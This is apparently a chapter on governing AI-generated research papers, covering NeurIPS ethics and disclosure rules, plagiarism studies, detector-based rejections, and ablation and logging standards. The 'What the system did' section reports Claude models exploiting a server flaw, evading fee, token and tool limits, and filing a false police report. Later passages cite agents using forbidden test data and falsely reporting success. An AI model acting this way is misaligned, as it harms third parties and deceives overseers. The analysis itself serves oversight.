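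## Ethics, disclosure and responsibility

A paper whose claims are all true may still be unacceptable because its authors underpaid participants, took somebody else's idea or released something dangerous. NeurIPS deals with these problems through its Code of Ethics, its plagiarism rules and authors' declarations.

### What the Code of Ethics covers

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics sets out duties on the research process, effects on society and steps to reduce harm. Authors must pay human participants fairly and follow their institution's procedures, which usually means getting approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines studies on people. These requirements also apply when a technical system interacts with participants in place of a researcher. Datasets should contain as little identifying information as possible. Authors should get consent from the people in a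 new dataset or explain why they could not, and they must respect licences.

Authors should also consider foreseeable harm from their results, for example to safety, security, privacy or the environment. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and prohibits work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Authors should limit harm by storing sensitive data securely and providing the documentation, licences and safeguards that the checklist also covers. Plagiarism and fraud fall mainly under a separate Code of Conduct.

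A reviewer who is sure of a major ethical problem ticks a box and describes the problem in the review. A reviewer who wants expert advice ticks one or more of eight categories, such as human subjects, data privacy, or safety and security, and the paper goes to ethics reviewers. The reviewer should not lower the score before the ethics review. Area chairs can also flag papers for ethics review.

Ethics reviewers only advise. They write comments, the authors can respond, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider the comments. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, which they do in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication, revoke a paper and inform the authors' institutions. But an ethics review begins only if a reviewer or area chair notices a possible ethical problem in the submission.

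### What the system did while it worked

An AI scientist system may work unsupervised for days, sometimes with internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models, working on real websites under similar conditions, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a small model told a police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case.

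Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's account doesn't show how often AI scientist systems misbehave, because it covers evaluations and internal use, not projects that led to conference papers. But research agents also need data and run into restrictions. DiscoveryAgent, for example, downloaded held-out test data against its instructions.

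If the same four things happened during the project behind a NeurIPS submission, the checklist would reveal them only when the author already knew about them.

| What the system did | Closest checklist item | What the author would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on somebody else's server | 9 (Code of Ethics) | What the system did online |
| Submitted a false report through a real form | 9 (Code of Ethics) | What the system did online |
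| Got around a fee or token to reach data | 12 (licences and terms of use) | How the system obtained the data |
| Evaded limits in its own web tool | None | Not applicable |

An author who had never opened the trace log could answer "yes" to item 9 in good faith. The items on human participants would not cover the false report, because the police officer who reads it isn't a participant in the study. A reviewer who somehow learned of the server incident could flag it under safety and security, although the Code's security guidance is about vulnerabilities in deployed applications.

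Even the company that made a model can have difficulty finding such events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January, and Anthropic found that case only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as severe. The logs of one research project are much smaller, so an author could have a model search all of them if they have been kept.

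NeurIPS could also ask whether the system had live internet access and whether anyone had checked what it did there. An admission that nobody had checked would be useful, even if it was embarrassing.

### Ideas taken without credit

Language models learn from millions of papers and can reproduce an idea without citing its source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to look for this in 50 AI-generated research documents. Ten were showcase papers by the first version of The AI Scientist, and four were sample proposals that Si and colleagues had released with a 2024 study. Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36, all new proposals, using the same study's code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

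In the 2024 study, experts rated AI-generated proposals as more novel than human ones, but nobody told them to look for copying. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the supposed sources' authors and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

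The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The total was 18 (36%) when cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors were included. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 showcase documents, which the developers had presumably chosen because they looked good. One of the five proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". It matched step by step a 2023 paper that used the term "weighted adjacency matrix" for the same object, and that paper's authors agreed that it was plagiarism.

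With 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from about 14% to 37%. Experts who expect plagiarism may also overreport it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by at least two points. A larger limitation is that the experts didn't examine human-written proposals in the same way, so we can't say how much worse the systems were than people. The models date from 2024, and most of the documents were plans, not finished papers.

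Automated plagiarism checks did poorly when they had to find the source themselves. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o detected the copying 89.0% of the time when given a proposal with its source, but 68.5% of the time when it had to find the source through a scholarly search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 88.8% to 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they gave it. Newer models with better search tools would probably do better, and a conference could afford to run them on every submission.

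Reviewers currently have to find the source themselves. NeurIPS tells reviewers who doubt a paper's novelty to provide references, which is fair to authors but means that a suspicion without a source counts for little. A paper can therefore receive a high originality score because none of its three reviewers had read the earlier work.

NeurIPS also requires authors to cite any paper that influenced the submission. Authors can usually remember what they read, but they may have no way of knowing about an influence that came through a model's training data, and even a complete trace log may not record it. Penalties for plagiarism include rejection of all the author's papers under consideration and a report to the author's institution, and they would fall on a person who may never have seen the copied work. NeurIPS lets the accused respond before the program chairs decide, and it seems reasonable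 to treat an author who searched hard for earlier work more leniently than one who submitted the system's output unread.

### Reviewers as experimental subjects

When developers submit AI-written papers to see whether reviewers will accept them, the reviewers become subjects of an experiment. In their test of The AI Scientist-v2, Lu and colleagues got the organisers' permission, let reviewers opt out, and obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's IRB.

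NeurIPS follows similar rules when it experiments on its own reviewers. An IRB approves each study, and NeurIPS informs reviewers through blog posts and, where relevant, consent forms. But an outside developer could do much less without giving an obviously false answer on the checklist. If the submitted paper were about image classifiers and involved no human participants, the developer could answer "N/A" to the two items on human subjects, even though the project itself was an experiment on the reviewers. The Code of Ethics also accepts an informal process, such as an internal ethics review, where no formal one exists, so a startup without an IRB could approve its own experiment.

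Reviewing AI-generated papers takes up reviewers' time even if they consent to it. The three workshop papers took nine reviews. A developer who sent 100 papers to a conference with three reviewers per paper would take up 300 reviews, even if they withdrew the papers afterwards. NeurIPS bans "thin slicing", the submission of several very similar papers in the hope that one gets in. That rule would stop a system from submitting 100 versions of one result, but not 100 papers on different topics.

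An author who submits an AI-generated paper because they believe in it isn't experimenting on reviewers, who volunteer to read whatever authors send, including a great deal of weak human work. The objection about consent therefore applies only to submissions meant to test the reviewers, while the objection about reviewers' time applies to both kinds and gets stronger as papers become easier to produce.

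### Who answers for an unchecked paper

The rule that human authors are responsible for the whole paper ensures that someone can be penalised, even if no one can explain the work.

Authors cannot always answer basic questions about the papers they submit. 机器之心 reports that in August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the editors-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to discuss them. One paper's authors withdrew it, one author was too busy, and another missed the appointment. Shah met the authors behind the other seven, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. For three of those papers, the authors could not answer the basic questions. The journal rejected all ten submissions.

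Shah had chosen papers that were already heading for rejection, so the result of three out of seven can't be generalized to all submissions. It also doesn't prove that AI wrote those three, since people sometimes put their names on a colleague's work that they don't understand. But a short conversation, with no detector, was enough to identify authors who could not take responsibility in any useful sense. NeurIPS could not interview every author, but it could interview a random sample, or those whose papers reviewers had questioned.

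The formal rules are strict enough for unchecked AI-generated papers. Under its 2025 policy, NeurIPS could revoke a publication for violations such as unsound content, including references taken from a language model without being checked. An author who submitted an AI-generated paper unread could hardly claim to have shown due diligence, but authors do not have to state how much they checked.

### What authors may leave unsaid

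Suppose a person gives an AI scientist system a topic, receives a finished paper four days later, reads the abstract and submits the paper to the main track. Under the 2026 handbook and checklist, that person could leave most of this undisclosed.

| Fact about the project | Whether the authors must disclose it |
|---|---|
| The finished method uses a language model | Yes, if that use is important, original or non-standard |
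| The system chose the idea and designed the experiments | Unclear, because the handbook's wording is narrower than item 16 of the checklist |
| The system wrote the prose | No |
| The system filled in the checklist | No |
| The paper reports 12 of the system's 300 experiments | Only that the project used more compute than the reported runs |
| Nobody read the code or the trace log | No |

The funding rules are stricter in one respect, since authors whose papers are accepted must declare outside support for any aspect of the work, including cloud computing and programming help. If an AI company had donated the model credits, the authors would probably have to name the company, even if they did not have to say that its model had done the research.

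Compulsory disclosure, as at ICLR, would close most of these gaps in principle, but Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, gives a reason to expect less in practice. Munger, a journal editor, received three requests in two months to review papers that appeared to be largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. Munger told the editors, who said they would do nothing about it. This evidence is limited to one reader's judgements about three papers, based on their style, but a disclosure rule mainly burdens the authors who obey it if editors don't enforce it.

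### The position-paper rejections of 2026

NeurIPS enforced a rule on AI writing in its 2026 track for position papers. Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper itself, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar small changes. Authors also had to declare how they had used AI. NeurIPS rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) without review for breaking the rule, and said it would reject another 123 (12.7%) unless their authors proved by 15 June that they had complied. The track's rate of rejection without review was also high the year before, at 21% (140 of 657 papers), mainly based on the standards in its call for papers (NeurIPS, 2025).

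The track's chairs used Pangram, a detector that divides a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. Its default passages are 250 to 350 words long, but the chairs used passages of about 100 words so that one AI-written sentence would not cause a whole page to be flagged. They combined the share of flagged passages with other evidence.

| Share of passages flagged | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
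|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another paper rejected without review | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or had not declared it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

Authors who wrote their own papers could object that the detector made a mistake. The chairs reply that audits of Pangram found a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper in this track. They also ran the detector, with its default passages, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed, and none reached 50%. Zero out of 159 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.9%, or 18 papers in 969. Detector error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 178 rejections,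 though it could explain a few.

The shorter passages also made the detector less likely to flag text. Of ten position papers that the chairs generated entirely with ChatGPT, only seven reached the 90% threshold. In another test, the chairs took a passage from each of ten human-written papers and had a model edit or rewrite it in various ways. The detector flagged none of the passages after permissible edits such as proofreading, but it flagged those the model had written.

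A correct detection may still be unfair, because an author who drafted an argument in Korean and had a model translate it may have done all the thinking. The chairs class translation and heavy line editing as "borderline permissible". The 123 asked for evidence could submit a version history showing the paper before and after the AI edits, but the 178 normally had no appeal. The weakest part of the scheme is the rule under which some authors lost a paper partly because a co-author had another one rejected. The chairs reply that volunteers shouldn't have to tell careful AI users from careless ones, so heavy users should keep records. NeurIPS published its explanation before the deadline for evidence, so it doesn't include how many of the 123 succeeded.

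ICML took a more cautious approach to reviewers who had broken a promise not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke this promise in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, and that ICML rejected 497 papers linked to them. ICML did not use a general AI-text detector, and a person checked every flagged review. This approach protects innocent reviewers better but probably misses many violations, since many reviewers in Dudík's survey admitted to breaking the ban.

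The position-paper chairs expect records of AI use to become a standard requirement. So far, NeurIPS has required them only for the prose of position papers. Main-track authors don't have to provide a trace log, which could show how a system selected its results.

### The case for the present rules

The main-track rule has an advantage over the position-paper rule because NeurIPS can apply it without knowing who or what wrote a paper. Authors are responsible for invented references or stolen data, whether the fault came from a model, a student or a contractor, so they can't use the AI system as an excuse. The rule also needs no detector, doesn't penalise people who write in a second language, and won't go out of date when the tools change.

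A similar defence applies to ethics review. It exists to prevent harm to participants, people whose data appear in a dataset, and people the results might affect. An AI-generated paper on faster matrix multiplication threatens none of them, and a privacy expert has nothing useful to add about who wrote it. Reviewers can report suspected plagiarism to the area chair, and concerns about scientific integrity to the chairs responsible for it. Sending every AI-generated paper to ethics reviewers would make it harder for them to spot the few that need their attention.

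Both arguments are good reasons to keep the rules, but they depend on somebody discovering the fault. Authors who broke into a server or copied a method themselves would normally know it, and fear of punishment might deter them, but those who delegated the work may not know, and the present rules give them little incentive to find out. NeurIPS could change this without judging authorship by having authors declare whether a person had checked the code, the logs, the references and the search for earlier work. An author who falsely claimed to have read the logs could not blame the AI system for the false claim.

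## Should reproducibility and ablation standards differ for automated research?

NeurIPS gives the same checklist to an author who ran eight experiments by hand and an author whose system ran 300. Some conference organisers and researchers prefer one standard for every paper, while others want more evidence from automated projects, or labels and separate venues for them. A few conferences have instead begun to limit how much each person can submit and to test whether authors understand their own work.

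### One standard for every paper

The *Call for Papers* for AI for Meta-Science, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on how AI is changing research, applies the single standard by judging all technical papers on soundness, novelty and relevance. The workshop encourages but does not require authors to describe briefly what AI systems contributed, and it holds the human authors responsible for the content. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has moved in the same direction. It banned LLM-generated text in 2026, but Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose substantive uses, such as generating ideas, and take full responsibility.

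The best argument for applying the same standards to automated research is that a training method works or fails regardless of who tested it. It is also hard to say which papers a special rule would cover. Even at Agents4Science, where an AI system had to be the first author, Bianchi and colleagues found that only 16.7% of accepted papers used a specialised research agent. Most authors used general-purpose language models, so a rule written for AI scientist systems could have missed about 40 of the 48 papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI use in research is becoming "a governance problem rather than a detection problem".

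Weak reproducibility also occurs outside automated projects. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that relied on language models. The replicators fully reproduced none of the studies whose materials could be run.

The reply is that reviewers have never judged the paper alone, because they also assume that somebody watched the experiments and remembers what failed. This assumption does not hold for a system's 300 runs. But a conference can address this objection without a rule about machines by asking every author how many configurations they tried and how they chose the ones they reported. The student could answer briefly for eight configurations, while the person with the AI scientist system would have to explain how they chose from 300. This is probably the most defensible form of the single standard, because the burden grows with the size of the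 search and nobody has to decide who counts as the researcher.

### Mandatory logs and code

Luo and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for AI-generated research, under which journals and conferences would require and audit the code and the trace logs of the entire research process. They also ask developers to make their systems document every step. Their main evidence is the experiment in which an auditor did no better than chance with only the paper, but much better with the logs and code.

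The difference in effort also supports a separate rule for automated research. An AI scientist system can write a trace log automatically, whereas a human team would have to keep a laboratory diary to produce a comparable record. It is reasonable to ask for these logs when they take almost no effort to produce, even if the same request would be excessive for a human team.

The main objection is that the rule applies only to people who admit that a system did the research. Luo and colleagues themselves warn that acceptances of AI-generated papers give unscrupulous researchers a reason to flood conferences with such papers under their own names. Those researchers would not disclose the system, so only honest authors would do the extra work.

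### A checklist with minimum evidence

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding et al.) gives a more specific checklist of what authors should report, and it ties each of the eight items to a way in which automated research goes wrong.

| What authors disclose | Failure it targets | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where people intervened | Hidden human labour | A list of the interventions |
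| Code | Runs that nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs |
| Random seeds or trace logs | Runs that nobody can reproduce | An artifact that others can rerun |
| How the system checked novelty | Exaggerated novelty | The method, with a checked sample |
| Attempts and selection policy | Post-hoc selection | The number of attempts and the selection rule |
| Origin and strength of the baselines | A weak baseline | The source and the tuning budget |
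| Independence of the reviewer | Circular evaluation | An evaluator other than the system that made the claim |
| Preregistered hypotheses | Biased choice of problems | A timestamped registration |

The survey measured how often existing systems meet the first five items, but it only proposes the last three. Under its instructions, a link to a repository counts only if the repository includes the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the claimed result. A trace must contain the seed and the record of prompts, tool calls, models and outputs, so a screenshot or a selected transcript is not enough. For novelty, authors should name the literature they searched and have someone independently verify a sample, because a language model's check of its own idea is weak evidence.

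Two items would fill gaps at NeurIPS. Under the "attempts and selection policy" item, an author who ran 300 experiments would have to report that number and the rule for selecting among them, which the NeurIPS checklist does not require. Under the baseline item, authors would have to report the baseline's tuning budget and any changes they or the system made to the baseline. This would address a common way to manufacture a gain, which is to tune the new method for days and the old one for an hour.

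However, the checklist has no item on ablations, and a system could fill it in falsely, as it could the NeurIPS checklist. The survey describes an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified. To address this, the survey proposes writing disclosures in a form that outside software can read, rerun and score. This would work for code and seeds, but no program could confirm that a list of human interventions is complete without a trustworthy log.

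### Replacing the PDF

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, would go further and make the PDF a secondary product. In their proposal, researchers publish an "agent-native research artifact", a set of folders that an AI agent can search and run. It has four layers:

- the scientific logic, including each claim and the experiment meant to test it
- the code, with every setting explained
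- an exploration graph, which records questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction
- the evidence, meaning the raw outputs behind each claim.

A background program compiles these layers from the researcher's conversations with a coding agent. It labels each event by origin, such as a decision by the researcher or a suggestion from the AI.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary papers leave out too much. They checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 ICML papers, and the PDFs fully specified only 45.4% of them. In a separate set of 24,008 agent runs on research engineering tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. A conventional paper would omit most of those failed runs, so the next group would pay to repeat them.

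In their tests, agents with the new artifacts answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents with the PDF and code repository. Reproduction success rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. The layers can also be opened separately, so an agent checking a result can receive the code and experimental plan without the evidence folder, which keeps it from copying the expected number. This would have prevented the RECLAIM attempts in which agents reported a figure from the authors' files instead of measuring it.

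These results are about agents using research, and are little evidence of whether reviewers would catch more flaws. More than a third of the reproductions still failed. A language model also writes the artifact, so it can misdescribe an experiment there as it can in a paper. The format removes hedges and subjective qualifiers to save space, which seems a mistake for peer review, because reviewers need those words to judge whether authors are candid about weaknesses.

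Liu and colleagues also report that records of failed attempts helped agents make faster progress on open-ended tasks but sometimes kept a capable agent from looking beyond what others had tried. This drawback matters for future research but hardly at all for review, so a conference could reasonably adopt the exploration graph as a supplement to the PDF.

### Labels and separate venues

Agents4Science is the working example of treating automated research separately. Authors complete an AI-involvement checklist, choosing one of four levels for each stage of the project.

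| Level | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95% |
| B | People did 50–95% |
| C | AI did 50–95% |
| D | AI did at least 95% |

The checklist covers four stages of research: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. Someone who supplied the question and left the rest to a system might answer A (human) for the first stage and D (AI) for the other three. A reviewer would then know that perhaps nobody remembers the experiments. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist.

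A separate venue also removes the reason to hide AI use, since everyone there has used it. Agents4Science invited authors to describe the limitations of their AI models, and many did. Some wrote that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related", which a NeurIPS author would be unlikely to volunteer.

The percentages are vague because they could refer to hours, decisions or lines of code, so two honest authors could give different answers for the same project. A person who spends ten minutes rejecting a system's first three ideas may have done 1% of the work by time but made the project's most important decision. The checklist also has no place for the number of experiments or the rule for selecting among them, which a reviewer needs more than the letter to judge soundness.

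Labels could also bias reviewers against a paper before they read it, and authors who want a NeurIPS paper on their CV would still submit to NeurIPS even if there were a separate venue. STOC, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, suggests that all papers include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if the authors used no AI. This addresses the stigma because the paragraph's presence does not show that a paper used AI.

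### Limits on volume and tests of understanding

Besides its concern about labels, STOC says of its 2027 conference that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. It expects too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions. It cites ICLR's growth from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

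The conference therefore adopted several rules as an experiment. Each person may be an author on at most five submissions. Submissions carry the authors' names and are public, which should discourage unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the conference expects them to disclose it fully.

Each submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. STOC lets authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must be visible and give the talk. The video can't add a missing proof or correct an error. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

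The best argument for these rules is that reviewers have little time and the other proposals would take up more of it. Kong and colleagues cite one system that generated papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. With a cap of five, the second system's operator would have to discard 95 papers or find 19 more people willing to sign.

The cap has not prevented rapid growth. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice the number in each of the two previous years and slightly above STOC's estimate of 1,200 to 1,600. There might have been even more without the rules. But a cap affects only people who would have submitted more than five papers, so it would not limit a thousand newcomers who submit one or two each.

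CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, limits each author to 25 papers for 2027. A further rule, aimed at newcomers, allows each person only one paper without an eligible reviewer among its authors. In practice, an eligible reviewer is someone with an earlier acceptance at a recognised venue. The rule protects the supply of reviewers, but a new research group with three good papers will have to choose one. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has introduced annual quotas. FOCS, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, is still undecided. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting views on changes to its review process until 4 January 2027.

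The video, like a TMLR editor's conversations with authors, tests something that no checklist can. However, 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each would take about 690 hours to watch, so reviewers will probably watch only when they are suspicious or stuck. Rejecting a paper based on the talk alone could also be unfair to someone who is nervous or presenting in a second language, although STOC considers requests for exceptions.

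For experimental papers, the larger problem is that an author can understand a result without knowing how the system selected it. A theory paper has to contain its proof, so an author who can explain the proof understands the evidence. An experimental paper's author could give an excellent talk about the winning method without knowing that it was the best of 300. If NeurIPS copied the video, it should have authors state in it how many experiments the system ran and why the paper includes the ones it does.

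### What cheap experiments change about ablations

Reviewers have tolerated missing ablations largely because experiments are expensive. This excuse is weaker for an AI scientist system that has spent days trying variants. The AI Scientist-v2 has a separate stage for ablations, after it builds a working prototype, tunes the hyperparameters and runs the main experiments.

Human authors can often run more experiments too, if they learn of a gap early enough. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of ICML authors with experimental results who answered a survey said the tool's feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Authors who respond may be unusually diligent, so the true share could be lower.

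Ablation requirements for automated research should depend on what the ablations would cost compared with the search that produced the method. If a method has m removable parts, testing the full method and then removing one part at a time takes m + 1 configurations, while testing every combination takes 2^m. With six parts and five seeds, that means 35 runs or 320. If a system has already done 300 exploratory runs, the number of extra runs is a weak reason to omit the 35-run ablation. If a single run costs $100,000, expense is as valid a reason to omit ablations in automated research as it is in human research.

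Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose a full method scores 82%, and two of its parts both keep training stable. Removing either one leaves the score at 82%, because the other still works, but removing both lowers it to 78%. A researcher who tested only single removals would conclude that neither part matters. A method with six parts has 15 pairs, so testing every pair with five seeds takes another 75 runs. A student might reasonably skip these runs, but an automated system could finish them overnight for many small experiments.

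More ablations also give a system more comparisons to choose from. It could test all 15 pairs and report only the four that support its explanation. If the 15 tests were independent and no pair had any effect, there would still be a 54% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level.

Selection also causes a subtler error in ablations. In the earlier example of a hundred equally good variants, the true accuracy is 80.0% and the best single run shows about 81.25%. If the system removes one part from the winner and retrains it, the expected score is 80.0%, because the new run was not selected for luck. The part therefore appears to contribute about 1.25 points. The same will happen with every other part, so the paper's ablation table will show each component improving accuracy even though the method is useless.

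The remedy is to retrain the full method with fresh seeds alongside the ablated versions, and to use new test data if the search relied on the old test set. A reviewer can check for retraining in the PDF by comparing the full method's score in the ablation table with its score in the main results. If the two match exactly, the authors probably did not retrain it.

NeurIPS reviewers judge nine pages and may ignore the appendix, so if a paper reports 40 ablations, they could miss the two that matter. A sensible rule would require authors to decide which ablations test the main claim before running any, report those in the main text, and supply the others as a data file. Each row should point to the log of its run, since Jr. AI Scientist invented ablations when an LLM reviewer asked for them.

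### Ablating the method and ablating the research system

Some papers make claims about both a method and how it was discovered. An ordinary ablation tests only the claims about the method. To test the claims about its discovery, researchers have to change the research system by withholding human hints, cutting the search budget or substituting another model.

In an imaginary paper that needs both, the abstract states that an AI scientist system, working without human guidance, discovered a training recipe that raises accuracy on an image benchmark from 80.0% to 82.0%. The recipe combines a new way of distorting the training images, an extra term in the loss function and a new learning-rate schedule. The system's opening prompt included the sentence "image distortions may be worth exploring".

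The authors first ablate the recipe, retraining each version with five fresh seeds. The standard error of each mean is about 0.2 points.

| Version of the recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.0% |
| Full recipe | 81.6% |
| Without the image distortions | 80.1% |
| Without the extra loss term | 81.6% |
| Without the new schedule | 81.5% |

The gain is real but smaller than the abstract claims, and nearly all of it comes from the distortions.

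They then ablate the research system, running it five times in each condition. A run succeeds if its final method beats the baseline by at least one point on new data.

| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 4 of 5 |
| Without the hint in the prompt | 0 of 5 |
| 30 experiments instead of 300 | 2 of 5 |
| A cheaper language model | 4 of 5 |

By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as 4 to 0 would occur only about 5% of the time if the hint made no difference. The words "without human guidance" should therefore be removed. The smaller budget may have hurt, but a gap of 4 to 2 would arise by chance about half the time. Five runs are too few to tell whether it did, or to show that the cheaper model is just as good.

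Together, the two tables show that the recipe works because of the distortions and that the system found a good recipe only when a person suggested distortions, so the most useful idea in the paper seems to have come from the prompt.

A paper needs only the first table if it claims only that the recipe works, but the second is the most important if the paper presents a new AI scientist system. The list of interventions in *Autonomous Research Agents* would show that there was a hint, but not how much depended on it.

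The cost of system ablations varies widely. The 20 complete runs in this example would cost $300 at $15 each, but $60,000 at $3,000 each, the model budget in the shadow evaluations. A reviewer shouldn't demand the $60,000 version from a university group, which could instead claim less about how independently the system worked.

### Whether to require a process rerun

The process reruns in the first row of that second table would be impractical to require for every AI-generated paper. Developers retire models, sometimes within a year or two, and a run with the successor tests a different system. A conference would also need weeks of computing for each long project.

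When rerunning an automated research process fails to reproduce a finding, the failure is hard to interpret because the process is random. If a system misses the original finding in all five reruns, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten failed reruns out of ten, the upper limit is still 26%. A method may also be good even if the system finds it only once in 20 attempts.

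Successful reruns of the research process can also mislead, because the system may make the same mistake each time. The agent in Jr. AI Scientist repeatedly wrote methods that relied on sorted test batches. A rerun could have produced another invalid gain and made the result look well supported.

For a claim about a method, a replication with independent code and new data is better evidence than a rerun of the research process, and it should be enough. How the idea arose no longer matters once somebody else has shown that it works. Authors who claim that a system can make discoveries reliably do need to rerun the process. They should do this before submission, while the model is still available, and report the number of attempts and successes. Other authors should keep the prompts, model version and logs so that readers can at least see what happened the first time.

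### Anonymity, confidentiality and who reads the logs

Requiring logs conflicts with anonymous review because logs often contain user names, folder paths, email addresses and references to private repositories. STOC avoids this problem because it has given up anonymity. NeurIPS would have to let authors edit the logs, which would make the logs less trustworthy.

Logs can also contain passwords, licensed data, company code and ideas the system has not yet tried. Authors would have good reason to worry that competitors would use those ideas. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a record format that could help. It identifies each file by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. Authors could submit the hashes with the paper and show the files only to an auditor bound by confidentiality,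 who could confirm that nobody had changed them since the deadline.

No reviewer could read the logs in full. Kong and colleagues report that the system with 100 papers consumed 11.4 billion tokens, or 114 million per paper. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one paper's share would take about 5,700 hours to read. Much of this is the same text fed to the model repeatedly, but even 1% would take about 57 hours.

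Yin and colleagues, who work at Argonne National Laboratory, suggest organising the record around claims so that reviewers can check a few risky ones. They ask venues and tool builders to adopt five minimum requirements:

- give every important object, such as a table, a code version or a claim, its own identifier
- record which earlier objects each one came from
- attach each score to the object it judges
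- link each claim to its evidence, if possible to the exact value
- keep human interventions and rejected candidates in the log.

In their example, a draft claims an improvement of 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log records a smaller gain or none. A reviewer asks for all claims that failed verification and sees the claimed value next to the recorded one. This is much faster than reading model calls in order. Finding post-hoc selection would take more judgement, since every number might match the log, but the reviewer could at least count the rejected candidates.

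A language model could read the logs first. In July 2026, TMLR announced an experiment in which every submission receives one AI-generated review, limited to soundness, alongside the human reviews. A conference could give an AI reviewer the logs under the same confidentiality rules. A person would still have to check its findings, because the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested flagged many clean projects.

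### Honest declaration and the ICML experiment

All these proposals depend to some extent on authors telling the truth. The best evidence on compliance comes from ICML 2026, where Dudík and other researchers ran a randomised experiment on rules for reviewers. One policy banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers.

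Authors could insist on the ban. Of the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors did not, the experimenters randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. The choice of policy made almost no difference to decisions. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

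In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it did not allow. Only 1,486 people completed the survey, so they may not be typical. The 22.5% is probably too low, because ICML had excluded the reviewers it caught breaking the ban.

ICML caught far fewer. It hid instructions in the PDFs telling language models to include two particular phrases in their output. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both. This method worked only when a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and left both phrases in the review, so it was bound to miss many violations.

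The ban still changed behaviour. The experimenters also randomly assigned policies to reviewers who had said they would accept either. In a sample of reviews, the detector Pangram classified 48.2% of those written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of the others. Dudík reports that people who broke the rules often blamed their workload or were unsure what the rules allowed.

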